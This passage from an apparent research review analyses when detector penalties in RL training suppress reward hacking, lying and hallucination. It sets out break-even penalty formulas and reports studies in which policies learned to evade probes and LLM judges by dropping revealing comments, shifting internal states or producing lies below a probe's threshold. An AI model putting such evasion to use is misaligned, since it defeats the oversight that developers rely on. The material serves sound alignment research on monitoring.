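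By this rule, a simulated detector with 70% accuracy should fail, since at a 35% solve rate cheating earns 1.4 and honest work earns 0.65. Wong and colleagues report that their simulated detectors with 70% and 90% accuracy matched or outperformed real detectors of similar or higher accuracy. This result only compares detectors with each other, so many runs may still have ended in cheating under the 70% detector.

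### What real detectors would have to charge

Real detectors have different error rates on cheating and on honest work, so the general form of the condition is more useful. Rearranging it shows that honest work earns more reward than open cheating when the penalty λ is greater than (1 − s)R / (t − f). The table shows this threshold for R = 3, using detection rates that Wong and colleagues measured before training.

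| Detector | t − f | Penalty needed at 20% solved | At 35% | At 49% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, strict threshold (0.85) | 0.12 | 19.7 | 16.0 | 12.5 |
| Probe, middle threshold (0.48) | 0.41 | 5.8 | 4.7 | 3.7 |
| Probe, lenient threshold (0.29) | 0.48 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| LLM judge (Qwen3 235B) | 0.64 | 3.8 | 3.1 | 2.4 |
| Simulated detector, 90% accurate | 0.80 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 1.9 |

With the probe at the middle threshold, a 3-point penalty left most runs cheating. At a 35% solve rate, the penalty would have had to be 4.7 to remove the advantage of cheating. At 3 points, an undisguised cheat received an average reward of about 1.97, compared with about 1.26 for an honest attempt. The policy did learn to evade the probe, which raised the reward for cheating further, but cheating would have been the better-rewarded choice even without evasion. These runs are therefore weak evidence that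 evasion defeats an adequate penalty.

The judge is a closer case. At a 35% solve rate, its 3-point penalty was just short of the 3.1 points needed to offset the gain from cheating, so even a small loss of accuracy during training would make cheating clearly more rewarding. Most of the runs with the judge also ended in cheating.

Doubling the penalty to 6 points would make honest work score higher on average than cheating under the middle-threshold probe. Wong and colleagues found that heavier penalties and more lenient thresholds suppressed more cheating, as the inequality implies, though heavy penalties added a risk of collapse.

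An average solve rate also hides differences between problems. GRPO compares responses to the same problem, so each update depends on the solve rate for that problem. With the 90% detector and a 3-point penalty, the break-even solve rate is 20%. On a problem the model never solves, an honest attempt earns 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, while a cheat earns 0.8. Training then encourages cheating on problems below the break-even rate and discourages it on those above, and the outcome depends on which effect generalizes more strongly.

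A developer who wants honest work to earn more reward than cheating on every problem should therefore set s to zero, which gives the stricter condition λ(t − f) > R. The penalty must then be above 3.75 instead of 2.4 for the simulated detector, and above about 7.2 for the probe at the middle threshold.

### Easier problems

If the solve rate matters this much, training on easier problems should reduce cheating. Wong and colleagues tested this with three training sets of equal size. Before training, the model solved 20% of the hard set, 38% of the medium set and 49% of the easy set. They used the hard set in all their other experiments. They tested all the trained models on the same problems.

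Without any detector, all ten runs on the hard set ended in cheating, compared with six of ten on the easy set. Cheating also took hold about 70 steps later on average on the easy set. Runs with a probe or judge penalty also showed less cheating on easier problems. Final performance on the test problems, measured with the loophole closed, was about 4 percentage points higher after training on the easy set.

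A later start could have left too little time for cheating to spread, so the researchers extended the easy runs from 400 to 800 steps. Cheating rates hardly changed, so a lack of time probably doesn't explain why four runs had stayed honest.

The direction of these results fits the inequality, but it can't explain the four honest runs. Without a detector, λ is zero and the condition for honesty becomes 0 > (1 − s)R, which can never hold. Even a model that solved every problem would only earn as much honestly as by cheating. Based on average reward, cheating should have prevailed in every run, including those on the easy set.

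The way advantages are calculated is a better explanation. A lone cheat gets an advantage of +3.9 only if all 15 honest attempts in its group fail. If eight of them pass, the cheat gets only about +0.9, and so does each honest success. Together, the honest successes then reinforce honest work more than the rare cheat reinforces cheating. If all 15 honest attempts pass, every reward in the group is equal and the cheat gets no reinforcement. Wong and colleagues give a similar explanation, that correct responses act as a regulariser, which keeps the model near its existing behaviour.

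A higher solve rate reduces the penalty needed to make honest work more rewarding than cheating. It also weakens the reinforcement a cheat gets when it first appears. The experiment without a detector demonstrates only the second effect.

### What happens when the penalty weight changes

Jiang and colleagues varied the penalty. Their agent, Qwen3-8B, had up to three turns to solve a competition programming problem, with feedback from the tests after each failure. In the reinforcement learning runs, it couldn't edit the tests. It cheated by printing the expected outputs directly or by handling the visible test inputs as special cases.

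The prompt told the agent to make the tests pass "BY ANY MEANS NECESSARY" and said that a program which recognised the example inputs would count as success. Before any reinforcement learning, the agent took such shortcuts in 22% of attempts with those sentences in the prompt and 0.9% without them. The penalty therefore had to overcome an explicit permission, and "cheating" is a slightly unfair word for following it. The permission also made cheating common from the start, so training could compare it with honest work straight away.

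Each training step used eight attempts at one of 200 problems. A pass earned 1 point, and every attempt lost λ times its detector score. Every 20 steps, the agent attempted 60 held-out problems, and GPT-5.4 judged whether each passing solution was honest.

The researchers compared two kinds of probe. The first, called HACKTRACE, reads internal states while the agent writes its code. The second, a self-report probe, takes the finished files, appends the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and the answer "Yes", and reads the model's internal state at that answer.

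Some runs included extra problems whose visible tests contained a deliberately wrong expected value. No honest program can pass those tests, so the solve rate on these problems is zero. The table gives the share of passing solutions that were cheats, averaged over evaluations from step 20 to step 120.

| Penalty weight λ | Training problems | No penalty | HACKTRACE probe | Self-report probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
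| 0.5 | solvable and impossible | 81.6% | 81.3% | 52.5% |
| 1 | solvable and impossible | 81.6% | 29.8% | 38.8% |
| 2 | solvable only | 85.1% | 2.4% | 15.5% |
| 10 | solvable and impossible | 81.6% | 2.7% | 4.4% |
| 10 | solvable only | 85.1% | 4.7% | 3.8% |

A second version of the HACKTRACE probe, fitted on more complete labels, brought the share down to 1.4–3.0% at weights of 2 and 10.

Jiang and colleagues tested the low weights only with the impossible problems included, so the jump between λ = 1 and λ = 2 also reflects a change in the problem set. That change can't explain most of the effect, though, because a weight of 10 worked about equally well on both sets. The 15.5% is less certain because it comes from the eight runs in the paper's main results, while an appendix gives 2.8% for four runs.

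At λ = 1, the HACKTRACE probe gave passing cheats an average score of 0.89 and failed attempts 0.05, so a passing cheat still received an average reward of 0.11, while a failed attempt received −0.05. Those are the only two outcomes on an impossible problem, so training reinforced the cheat.

With continuous scores, the average score replaces the flag rate, and the strict condition λ(t − f) > R gives a break-even weight of R/(t − f). For the HACKTRACE probe, this is 1/(0.89 − 0.05), or about 1.2. The self-report probe scored cheats at 0.67 and failures at 0.13, so its break-even weight is about 1.9. The weights of 0.5 and 1 are below both break-even values, and the weights of 2 and 10 are above both. The self-report probe's break-even weight is close to 2, which may be why it let some cheating through at that weight.

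This agreement did not fully hold when Jiang and colleagues trained some of the runs for longer at λ = 1. By steps 260–360, the policies with the HACKTRACE penalty had stopped cheating, even though a caught cheat still outscored an honest failure. Half of the self-report policies' passes were still cheats, and the proportion varied widely between the six runs.

The rewards on the solvable problems may explain this. Under the HACKTRACE penalty, an honest pass on those problems earned 0.99 and a cheat earned 0.11. Under the self-report penalty the gap was narrower, 0.93 against 0.33, and cheating on the impossible problems earned a higher reward. If habits learned on one kind of problem carry over to the other, the HACKTRACE penalty favours honesty more strongly than the self-report penalty.

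The same reasoning gives the wrong answer at λ = 0.5. The HACKTRACE probe again penalised cheating more than the self-report probe did (0.44 points compared with 0.35), yet the policies trained against it cheated more, and the share of cheating rose to 95% when runs were continued. Jiang and colleagues say they can't explain this. Average rewards indicate roughly where a penalty becomes large enough, but below that point they don't reliably predict how much cheating remains.

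A smaller replication on another model supports the main result. Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on short Python exercises that showed one test and hid the rest. Longer code earned slightly less reward, which gave hard-coded answers a small advantage. Without a self-report penalty, seven of ten runs ended in cheating, two collapsed and one stayed honest. With the penalty at λ = 10, two ended in cheating, one collapsed and seven were honest. The average share of problems on which the code passed all the tests rose from about 1% to 29%.

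### Tasks where honesty is cheap

In all of these coding tasks, an honest attempt can fail, and a failed attempt gets little or no reward. Wong and colleagues built two tasks that reward honesty differently, and trained the same small model on them.

In the first, medical chat, a patient asks a question and suggests a diagnosis that is wrong half the time. A response earns 1 point if it agrees with a physician's answer, and half a point if it is wrong but agrees with the patient. A model that always sides with the patient therefore earns about 0.75 points on average. The untrained model answered only 25% of the training questions correctly, so it would have earned about half a point more by siding with the patient than by giving its own answer.

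The researchers' first probe there caught 18% of such responses and wrongly flagged 10% of the others. With a penalty of 1 point, agreeing raised the average penalty by at most 0.08 points, far below half a point, and the penalty did not reduce the behaviour at all.

The untrained model answered 56% of an easier set of questions correctly, which cuts the advantage of agreeing to about 0.19. Wong and colleagues combined this set with a more lenient threshold and used screening instead of the penalty. The rate of wrongly siding with the patient then fell by 22 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without the loophole. The easier questions explain only part of this drop, because the other two changes also contributed.

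In the second task, the model writes a one-paragraph biography of a famous person. The reward adds up scores for detail, correctness and quality. The detail score counts up to 15 checkable claims, whether or not they are true, and it has double weight, which creates the loophole. The trained model filled its paragraphs with invented dates and names. Its detail score rose from 0.30 to 0.96, while the share of its claims supported by a reference article fell from 23% to 11%.

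With the double weight, those paragraphs scored 2.42, while the more accurate paragraphs of a model trained without the loophole would have scored about 1.8. The model had no good honest alternative. It didn't know many more facts, and admitting ignorance was its worst option because a paragraph with no checkable claims scored zero for both detail and correctness.

Prasad, Watts, Merullo and colleagues (2026) also trained a model not to hallucinate, but in their setup honesty was easier than evasion. In *Features as Rewards*, one set of probes flags claims that the model has probably made up. The model can then retract or correct them, and other probes grade the revision to determine the reward. With the probes running alongside it, the trained model was 58% less likely to hallucinate than the original. The probes could still detect hallucinations in the trained model.

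The option to retract raises s in the inequality almost to 1, because a model that doesn't know when someone was born can always withdraw the date. The temptation (1 − s)R is then close to zero, and even a modest detector can make honesty the more rewarding strategy. However, a model can also avoid hallucinating by claiming nothing. To counter this, the researchers multiplied the probes' reward by an LLM judge's scores for whether the text was readable and on topic.

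That experiment also guarded against evasion by having the probes read the text through a frozen copy of the original model, so changes in the trained model's internal states couldn't affect the reward. The 58% includes the benefit of running the probes at the time of use, so training accounts for only part of it. The result is consistent with the idea that training produces honesty when honesty is easier than evasion, but it doesn't isolate that effect.

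### What average rewards leave out

The inequality compares strategies as if the policy had all of them available, but training can only reinforce responses that the policy actually writes. This can keep a policy honest, as in the four honest runs on the easy problems, where cheating would have earned more reward every time. It can also favour cheating, because a model that would eventually solve most problems may solve few at first, and a cheat that appears early only has to earn more reward than honest work does at that stage.

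Evasion is more likely to emerge when a training run contains more attempts. Wong and colleagues' policy wrote 256 responses at each of 400 steps, or about 102,000 per run. A disguise that appears once in 50,000 responses would probably turn up at least once. Jiang and colleagues' agent made eight attempts at each of 120 steps, or 960 in total, and even their extended runs of 360 steps contained only 2,880. The same disguise would probably never appear in those runs. This difference in scale may be one reason Jiang and colleagues' probe penalty held up better, and it calls for caution in applying their result to larger training runs.

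The other omission is the empty response, which scores zero if the detector ignores it. To beat it, honest work has to earn more than zero, which requires sR > fλ and so sets an upper limit on the penalty. Combined with the lower limit, this means that λ must lie between

(1 − s)R / (t − f) and sR / f

Such a value exists only if the false positive rate is lower than the solve rate multiplied by the true positive rate (f < st). When honest attempts often fail, even a low false positive rate can violate this condition.

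The lenient probe threshold in Wong and colleagues' coding task breaks this rule. At a 35% solve rate, honest work beats open cheating only if the penalty is above 4.0. Even with the half point for compiling code, it beats an empty response only if the penalty is below 3.9, so no fixed penalty meets both conditions. At the middle threshold, any penalty between 4.7 and about 16 would meet both, as long as the detection rates stay where they started.

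Late in Jiang and colleagues' 120-step runs at λ = 10 on solvable problems, the self-report penalty subtracted an average of 1.99 points from honest solutions that passed, which had earned only 1 point for passing. The HACKTRACE penalty subtracted 0.05. Few of these honest solutions would usually count as suspicious, since only 2.9% scored above 0.5 on the self-report probe. But the penalty was 10 times the score, even when the score was low, so an average score of 0.2 led to a 2-point deduction.

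The researchers continued ten pairs of these runs to step 360. Under the self-report penalty, honest passes fell from 18.5% of attempts at step 120 to 2.2% at step 360, when 90% of attempts contained no program. Under the HACKTRACE penalty, honest passes fell from 24.3% to 21.8% over the same period. Neither group had any cheating passes on the held-out problems at step 360, so a developer who tracked only cheating would have rated the two penalties equally.

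The self-report method did not cause the problem. When Jiang and colleagues refitted that probe on more complete labels, honest passes stayed at about 26% of attempts over steps 260–360, and cheats made up 0.5% of passes. When they instead kept the original probe and penalised only the part of a score above 0.5, honest passes held at 17%, compared with 6% under the ordinary self-report penalty, but cheats made up 5% of passes instead of 0.6%.

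## What makes a detector strong enough

Any break-even penalty calculated before training assumes that the detector's error rates will stay the same, but each update changes the responses the detector has to score. A developer therefore needs to know both the detector's accuracy, meaning how well it separates cheating from honest work on responses collected before training, and its robustness, meaning how well it separates them on responses the policy writes after adapting to the penalty.

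Two detectors can have the same true positive rate but differ in how well they hold up during training. Suppose both catch 70% of the cheats in a test sample. The first makes random errors, so it flags any given cheat with a probability of 70%. The second flags every cheat of one type, which makes up 70% of the sample, and never flags the remaining type. Rewording a cheat doesn't help the policy evade the first detector. But the policy can evade the second by producing more of the type that detector misses, and training pushes it to do so because those cheats keep their full reward. The second detector's detection rate can then fall from 70% to zero without the policy learning a new type of cheat.

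What matters for honesty is therefore the lowest detection rate that the policy can reach. A detector is strong enough if, for every kind of cheat that the policy can find during training,

λ(t′ − f) + c > (1 − s)R

This is the cost condition for disguised cheating, where t′ is the detection rate for that kind of cheat and c is the reward lost by using it. The condition now has to hold for every cheat within the model's reach. Whether a detector is strong enough therefore depends on the policy, because a more capable model can write cheats that a weaker one can't. It also depends on the task, which determines how many ways there are to cheat and how often honest work succeeds, and on the amount of training, since a rare cheat is more likely to turn up in 100,000 attempts than in 1,000.

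### Lie detectors that looked accurate enough

Cundy and Gleave varied a detector's true positive rate while keeping the rest of the training procedure fixed. They built DolusChat, a dataset of about 65,000 examples. Each example has a system prompt that gives an assistant several facts, a user's question about one of them, and two prepared answers, one truthful and one that contradicts the facts. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to underage users. The finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened, and the deceptive answer is that nothing has.

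The set-up imitates a company that can't afford to have every answer checked carefully. Its cheap labellers prefer a lie to the truth when they don't notice the lie. The researchers trained a probe on the internal states of Llama-3.1-8B, using 5% of the data, and ran it on the rest. A careful labeller reviewed whatever the probe flagged, so a false alarm didn't lower a truthful answer's score. An undetected lie scored 2, the truth 1 and a detected lie −1.

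The researchers converted these rewards into simulated choices between the two answers, trained a reward model on the choices, and then used GRPO to train Llama against the reward model. Under their formula, an undetected lie is chosen over the truth 73% of the time. A detected lie should be chosen about 12% of the time, although they report 5%.

The probe was very accurate, with an AUC of 0.993. It caught about 68% of lies at a threshold where it wrongly flagged one truthful answer in a thousand, and about 91% at a threshold where it wrongly flagged one in a hundred.

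Average reward suggests that far less would have been enough. If the probe catches a share t of lies, a policy that lies without regard to the probe earns

2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t

A truthful answer always gets a reward of 1, while a lie gets 2 − 3t on average, where t is the detector's true positive rate. Telling the truth therefore gets the higher average reward when t is above one third. Cundy and Gleave use the same average in an appendix to estimate what a policy would do if it couldn't fool the detector. At a true positive rate of 70%, lying gets −0.1 on average, 1.1 points less than telling the truth.

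The GRPO policies lied in more than 85% of their answers when the detector's true positive rate was below about 70–75%. A policy trained with a detector that had a 57% true positive rate lied on 93 of 100 test prompts, while one trained with a 95% detector lied on 8.

The likely explanation is that the policies moved to lies that the probe caught less often than average. Lying earns more reward than honesty when the detection rate for the chosen lies is below one third, whatever the rate for lies in general. The 57% run fits this explanation well. An average lie in the dataset earned a reward of about 0.3 under that detector, but almost all of the trained policy's answers scored below the probe's threshold, where a lie earns 2. This is an inference, because the researchers don't report how the detection rate changed during training.

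The probe still had much of its signal when the threshold failed. Many of the policy's lies scored far above truthful answers but stayed under the threshold. A lower threshold would have caught them but produced more false alarms.

The true positive rate also affects how much the policy can learn about the detector. Among 60,000 lies, a detector with a 70% true positive rate misses 18,000, which the reward model can learn from, while one with a 95% rate misses only 3,000. Cundy and Gleave tested the effect of what the reward model learns by training a second one on the actual reward values instead of the noisy choices. Policies trained with this better-informed reward model became honest only above a true positive rate of about 75%, compared with about 60% for the ordinary one. The 60% is lower than the figure in their main text for the same kind of run, so these thresholds are rough.

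This makes the honest results somewhat less reassuring. The researchers attribute the policy's honesty at a true positive rate of about 90% to the reward model failing to pick up on the few lies that were rewarded. Those lies still existed, and a reward model that could learn from fewer examples might have found them.

Detecting more lies doesn't always make a policy more honest. In a variant without the careful labeller, every flagged answer earned −1, whether or not it was true. Most policies were honest at true positive rates of 80–90%, but lying increased again above 90%, where the probe also flagged many truthful answers. The researchers suspect that the false positives gave the reward model extra information about the probe. The runs were preliminary, and one policy that lied unusually often at 95% contributed to the increase.

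The thresholds probably won't transfer to other settings. A fixed rule generated all the preferences, the experiments used one dataset, and the largest policy had 8 billion parameters. A truthful answer was always available and always earned the same reward, whereas a coding model can make an honest attempt and fail. The results also depended on the algorithm and the strength of the KL penalty. Other settings are more likely to share the general finding that a detector can make lying less rewarding than honesty on average and still leave some lies rewarding enough to learn.

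### Random errors and systematic errors

Wong and colleagues compared random and systematic errors directly, using detectors they simulated by flipping true labels at random. They report that a simulated detector with 70% accuracy matched or beat both their real probe and their LLM judge at suppressing cheating and preserving the model's programming ability, even though the probe was 76% accurate before training and the judge 86%. The simulated detector flags 70% of cheats and 30% of honest responses, a gap of 0.40. The gap was 0.41 for the probe and 0.64 for the judge, so if only average rewards mattered, the simulated detector should have done no better than the probe and clearly worse than the judge.

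The simulated detector's only advantage was that its mistakes had no pattern for the policy to learn. This suggests that the judge lost much of its initial lead once the policy began to adapt.

Accuracy is a poor guide to strength, even before the model adapts to the detector. The coding probe caught almost seven times as many cheats at its lenient threshold as at its strict one, but its accuracy rose only from 67% to 70%.

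To find out what the judge's mistakes had in common, Wong and colleagues used a language model to list features of cheating responses and checked which ones correlated with wrong verdicts. One was text that explained or justified the code, even though the judge had instructions not to treat explanations as reliable. An explanation followed the code in 5% of cheats without a detector and in 29% when the judge supplied a penalty. Each correlation was tiny, typically around 0.03, so no single feature accounts for the evasion, and the features together look more like a drift in style than a trick.

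The researchers also compared four judges, all with the same instructions. The table gives their performance before training, and its last column shows how much accuracy each judge lost on responses from three runs in which the penalty came only from the Qwen3 judge.

| Judge | Accuracy before training | TPR | FPR | Accuracy lost after training against the Qwen3 judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 86% | 67% | 3.5% | 43% |
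| GLM 5.1 | 85% | 67% | 4.2% | 30% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 87% | 84% | 11.1% | 34% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 92% | 87% | 4.7% | 33% |

Wong and colleagues describe the four detectors as similar before training, though Kimi K2.5 looks clearly better than the rest. Qwen3 235B and GLM 5.1 make the most useful comparison because they were practically tied on every measure. When each served as the penalty in its own training runs, they differed in ways that the tests on the original responses could not have predicted. GLM 5.1 lost less accuracy and allowed less cheating, and the policies trained with it solved 19.4% of the test problems honestly, against 12.7% with Qwen3.

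More capable judges generally held up better, but the researchers want to see more judges tested before relying on this pattern. Letting a judge reason before answering did not consistently help. It improved Qwen3 but made GLM 5.1 worse, apparently because GLM with reasoning was more easily persuaded by comments that justified the cheat.

The last column matters most to anyone who plans to train against one judge and check the result with another. The other three judges never penalised the policy during training, yet they lost roughly 70–80% as much accuracy as the judge that did. Some of this loss may come from a larger share of cheating responses rather than from evasion. If nearly every response at the end of training is a cheat, accuracy is essentially the true positive rate, and the Qwen3 judge's accuracy would fall from 86% to 67% without any change in how the policy cheats. But the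 same effect would lower Kimi K2.5's accuracy only from 92% to 87%, and its actual loss was far larger. Wong and colleagues suggest that the judges may all have been too weak, or the prompting inadequate. All the judges used the same instructions, so a flaw there could have affected them all.

### Features that a cheat can't do without

Jiang and colleagues trained the same coding agent against detectors that used different information, each with a penalty weight of 10. Besides the HACKTRACE probe and the word-frequency detector, they tried one based on structural features of the code, such as how many of the expected test outputs are hard-coded in the program.

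The table shows how well each detector ranked responses before training, on problems where the agent couldn't edit the tests, and how it performed as a penalty once the runs continued past step 120. The AUC during training covers the policy's own passing solutions. The last two columns come from held-out problems.

| Detector used as the penalty | AUC before training | AUC during steps 121–240 | Cheats among passing solutions | Honest passes per attempt |
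|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies | 0.967 | 0.14 | 19.8% | 14.6% |
| Structural code features | 0.973 | 0.98 | 1.2% | 33.3% |
| HACKTRACE probe | 0.997 | 0.89 | 0.5% | 24.5% |

The two text-based detectors were almost equally accurate before training. After 240 steps, one was close to perfectly wrong and the other still worked.

The difference seems to lie in what each detector relied on. In the data collected before training, 93% of the cheating solutions examined named the shortcut in a comment, which made cheats easy to spot from their vocabulary. But a program runs just as well without comments, so the policy could drop them without losing reward. The later cheats contained few comments, and the word-frequency detector scored 339 of the 344 below 0.5. The structural detector relied on where a program gets its hard-coded answers, so to avoid it the policy would have had to change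 how it cheated, not just how it described the cheat.

A robust detector relies on something that is hard to remove, so c in the cost condition is large. A detector can be very accurate by relying on an incidental habit of the model, and standard accuracy tests don't penalise this.

A HACKTRACE probe was the held-out detector that still caught nearly all of the 344 cheats. The structural detector scored 78% of them above 0.5, and a version of it that used only seven features of the solution scored 89% above that threshold. In runs that used this smaller version as the penalty, cheats made up 10.5% of passing solutions over the first 120 steps, more than with the full structural detector. The smaller version's AUC stayed at 0.98, so the policy hadn't learned to evade it, but a detector can rank responses correctly and still give cheats scores too low to deter them.

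In the HACKTRACE row, the probe's AUC fell to 0.89 even though cheating had almost disappeared. Successful training removes the cheats that the detector catches easily, so the AUC is calculated on the few that remain, which are the hardest to catch. This affects any measure of robustness. A falling AUC is alarming when cheating is also increasing, as it was with the word-frequency detector.

These runs give only limited evidence about either detector. The word-frequency detector's collapse was uneven, with a few of the eight runs producing most of the cheats that brought the rate back to 46% in training. The confidence intervals are wide, from 0.08 to 0.78 for the AUC and from 0.5% to 48% for the held-out cheating rate. The structural detector's success has been shown only for the 1,920 attempts made in 240 steps. The agent also had an obvious way to cheat from the start, and the detector's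 features matched it. A policy with more time, or a task with more varied shortcuts, would be a harder test.

### What to train the detector on

A detector can also fail before the policy has adapted to it, if training produces a different kind of misbehaviour from the examples the detector learned from. Wong and colleagues trained a model to write biographies, using a probe that had learned from a general hallucination dataset. The probe caught 68% of the hallucinated responses in a test set, but only about 30% when hallucination rose sharply during training. Its false positive rate in the test set was 32%. If that rate stayed the same, the probe was no longer separating good responses from bad, and no penalty weight could have made it effective. The probe reduced hallucination only slightly, while a more capable LLM judge with a lower threshold suppressed it fully on the same task and with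 the same policy.

The obvious remedy is to collect examples of the behaviour that training actually produces. Wong and colleagues let models learn to cheat in three coding runs, trained a new probe on the resulting responses, and used it as the penalty in a second round of training. This probe had an AUC of 0.98 and caught 92% of cheats. Its reported precision implies a false positive rate of about 6%. At a 35% solve rate, the penalty needed for honesty to earn more reward than cheating is then about 2.3 points, below the 3 points they used.

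Cheating stayed suppressed when the researchers repeated the original three runs and when they did seven new runs with the training problems in a different order. The model's internal states did not shift in the repeated runs, but in the new runs they shifted enough to lower the probe's scores by an average of 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is similar to the average drop of 0.24 with the ordinary coding probe, where most runs ended in cheating. The probe seems to have been fully robust only when training followed almost the same path as the runs it had learned from, a condition the researchers consider impractical for most real training.

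False positives can explain why a policy would evade a detector without cheating, since even an honest policy benefits from avoiding false flags. In another run, the researchers used the ordinary probe at its lenient threshold, and it flagged about 60% of responses at the start. The policy never cheated, so every flag was a false alarm. Over 400 steps, the policy's internal states shifted and the flags almost disappeared. In one sense this made the probe more accurate, because it flagged far less honest work. Whether it would still have caught a cheat is unknown, since there were none to test it on.

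A detector's strength also depends on how its training examples are labelled. Suppose an agent tries to cheat by deleting a failing test, but another test still fails. Jiang and colleagues compared detectors trained to flag every attempt to cheat with detectors trained to flag only successful ones. On problems where the agent could edit the tests, detectors trained on successful cheats scored an AUC of 0.13 to 0.65, often worse than guessing, because their training data labelled failed attempts as innocent. Detectors trained on all attempts scored 0.96 to 0.998. The pattern reappeared with Llama-3.1-8B, but was much weaker on problems where the agent couldn't edit the tests. Labelling data by outcome can therefore produce a detector that rates a failed attempt to cheat as better than honest work.

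A detector trained on good labels can work somewhat outside its original setting. Jiang and colleagues removed the sentences in the agent's prompt that allowed shortcuts, then generated 4,000 new attempts, only 37 of which were cheats. Six detectors, with thresholds chosen for a 1% false positive rate on the old data, caught 70% to 87% of these cheats and flagged at most 0.4% of honest attempts. The catch rates are imprecise because there were so few cheats, and nobody was optimising against the detectors in this test.

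### Combining detectors

If two detectors each catch 70% of cheats and their misses are independent, flagging a response when either one fires catches 91%. If they miss exactly the same cheats, the combined rate stays at 70%. Combining detectors can also increase false positives. Two independent detectors that each wrongly flag 5% of honest responses together flag almost 10%.

Independence before training isn't enough, however, because training rewards responses that get past both detectors. Daniel Kokotajlo's proposal to train on some detectors while keeping dissimilar ones in reserve depends on whether that independence survives training, as does Neel Nanda's hope that different interpretability tools fail separately. In the experiments, four LLM judges from different developers, reading the same output under the same instructions, lost accuracy together. A word-frequency detector failed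 while a structural detector and a probe kept working. These results cover only a handful of detectors on two coding tasks, but they suggest that relying on different evidence matters more than coming from different developers.

Jiang and colleagues' combined detector adds four standardised scores with equal weights, three from internal states and one from features of the finished files. The three internal scores alone reach an AUC of 0.990, and the fourth raises this to 0.997. At a 1% false positive rate, the combination catches 99% of cheats, compared with 91–93% for the self-report probes. The code features work better when the agent edits the tests, and the probes work better when it can't.

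These figures measure accuracy, and the researchers report no training run that used the combination as the penalty. Adding the scores might be a weakness in such a run, because a very low score on one component can cancel a high score on another. A policy might then only need to defeat one component thoroughly. Flagging a response whenever any component fires would avoid this, but it would also increase the false positives that encourage empty responses and shifts in internal states.

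### Whether larger models make it harder

A detector can be larger than the policy without being strong relative to it. In Wong and colleagues' work, a policy with 4 billion parameters learned to get past a judge with 235 billion. The judge had to be right about every style of cheating the policy might try, and the policy had about 100,000 attempts to find one that the judge got wrong.

Some evidence suggests that probes detect lies better in larger models. Cundy and Gleave trained lie detectors on Llama models of four sizes, and the AUC rose from 0.981 at 1 billion parameters to 0.989 at 3 billion, 0.993 at 8 billion and 0.995 at 70 billion. This means the chance of ranking a truthful answer as more suspicious than a lie fell from 1.9% to 0.5%. Cundy and Gleave suggest that larger models represent deception more clearly. Wong and colleagues expect that probes may become harder to train on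 larger models, but they studied only one model size and offer this as a possible limitation of their work.

Cundy and Gleave also give a reason to expect the opposite effect on training, which is that larger models usually learn from fewer examples and so should need fewer undetected lies to work out what the detector misses. Raising the true positive rate from 90% to 99% would cut the undetected lies in their dataset from about 6,000 to 600. That reduction might stop a model that needs thousands of examples, but a few hundred could still be enough for a larger one. Results with their second reward model give this some support. It had more precise information about which lies were rewarded, and training with it required a higher true positive rate to produce honesty.

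The training runs at different model sizes don't settle whether faster learning makes the detector less robust. Policies with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters all became mostly honest when the detector's true positive rate was above 90%, and below that the results varied too much to show a trend. At 70 billion parameters, the detector was measured but no policy was trained against it. The rising AUC therefore shows that the detector gets more accurate, but not that it stays robust against a policy that learns faster.

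## Limiting how hard training pushes against the detector

A detector only has to catch the cheats that training finds, so a developer who can't improve the detector can restrict training's search instead. Researchers call the intensity of this search "optimisation pressure", a loosely defined term. A developer controls at least four factors that contribute to it: how freely the policy can try new responses, how many steps training lasts, how far the policy may move from the reference model, and how much of the reward depends on the detector.

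### How a KL penalty keeps evasion rare

The limit on distance has an exact theory. With a KL penalty, the policy π maximises

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π_ref is the reference model. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) over the policy's responses y. It is zero when the two models give every response the same probability, and it grows as they diverge.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) gives the policy that does best on this objective:

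π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here r(y) is the response's reward and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) rewrites the objective as β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*). The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is largest when π equals π*.

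In Bayesian terms, the reference probability is a prior and exp(r/β) is the evidence. An unlikely response needs a high reward to become common, and a smaller β increases the effect of each point of reward.

Z cancels out when comparing two responses, as in the ratio that *GARDO* (2025) derives for image generators. Suppose that honest work starts out N times as common as evasion, and that evasion earns Δ more reward. At the optimum, the odds of evasion against honest work are

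(1/N) × exp(Δ/β)

Evasion therefore stays the rarer of the two only if

β × ln N > Δ

For example, if evasion starts out a million times rarer than honest work but earns 1 point more, the two become equally common when β is about 0.072. This is 1 divided by the natural logarithm of a million, which is about 13.8.

| β | exp(1/β) | Evasion as a share of both |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 148 | 0.015% |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 2.2% |
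| 0.072 | 1.1 million | 52% |
| 0.05 | 485 million | 99.8% |

These figures illustrate the formula and are not fitted to data, because the million is assumed. Halving β squares the factor in the middle column, so the protection can disappear abruptly. A developer who lowers β in steps might see evasion go from almost absent to almost universal between one setting and the next.

The reward gap also varies from problem to problem. In a coding task, an undetected cheat and an honest pass usually earn the same reward, so Δ is zero and the optimum keeps the reference model's ratio between them at any β. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) describes training at this optimum as a filter, which changes how often the model gives accepted responses but not the mix among them. The KL penalty matters most on problems the reference model never solves honestly, because its honest attempts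 all fail and an undetected cheat earns more than any of them by the full reward for passing.

### How real training departs from the optimum

Training takes many small steps and may never reach the optimum. Li and colleagues measured the gap between the trained model and the optimum on a task small enough to compute every probability exactly. They trained a tiny transformer to maximise its reward on 64 single-digit multiplication problems with 100 possible answers. For each problem, the grader accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer. The accepted wrong answer represents a cheat that no detector catches.

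If training only filtered responses, the wrong answer's share of accepted responses would have stayed at about 13%. When each problem had its own wrong answer, the share fell to 2.5%. When all problems shared one wrong answer, it ended at 16% on average, but that average is uncertain because one of the ten runs collapsed and the median was only 11%. With three times the learning rate, the share rose in all ten runs, by an average of 60 percentage points.

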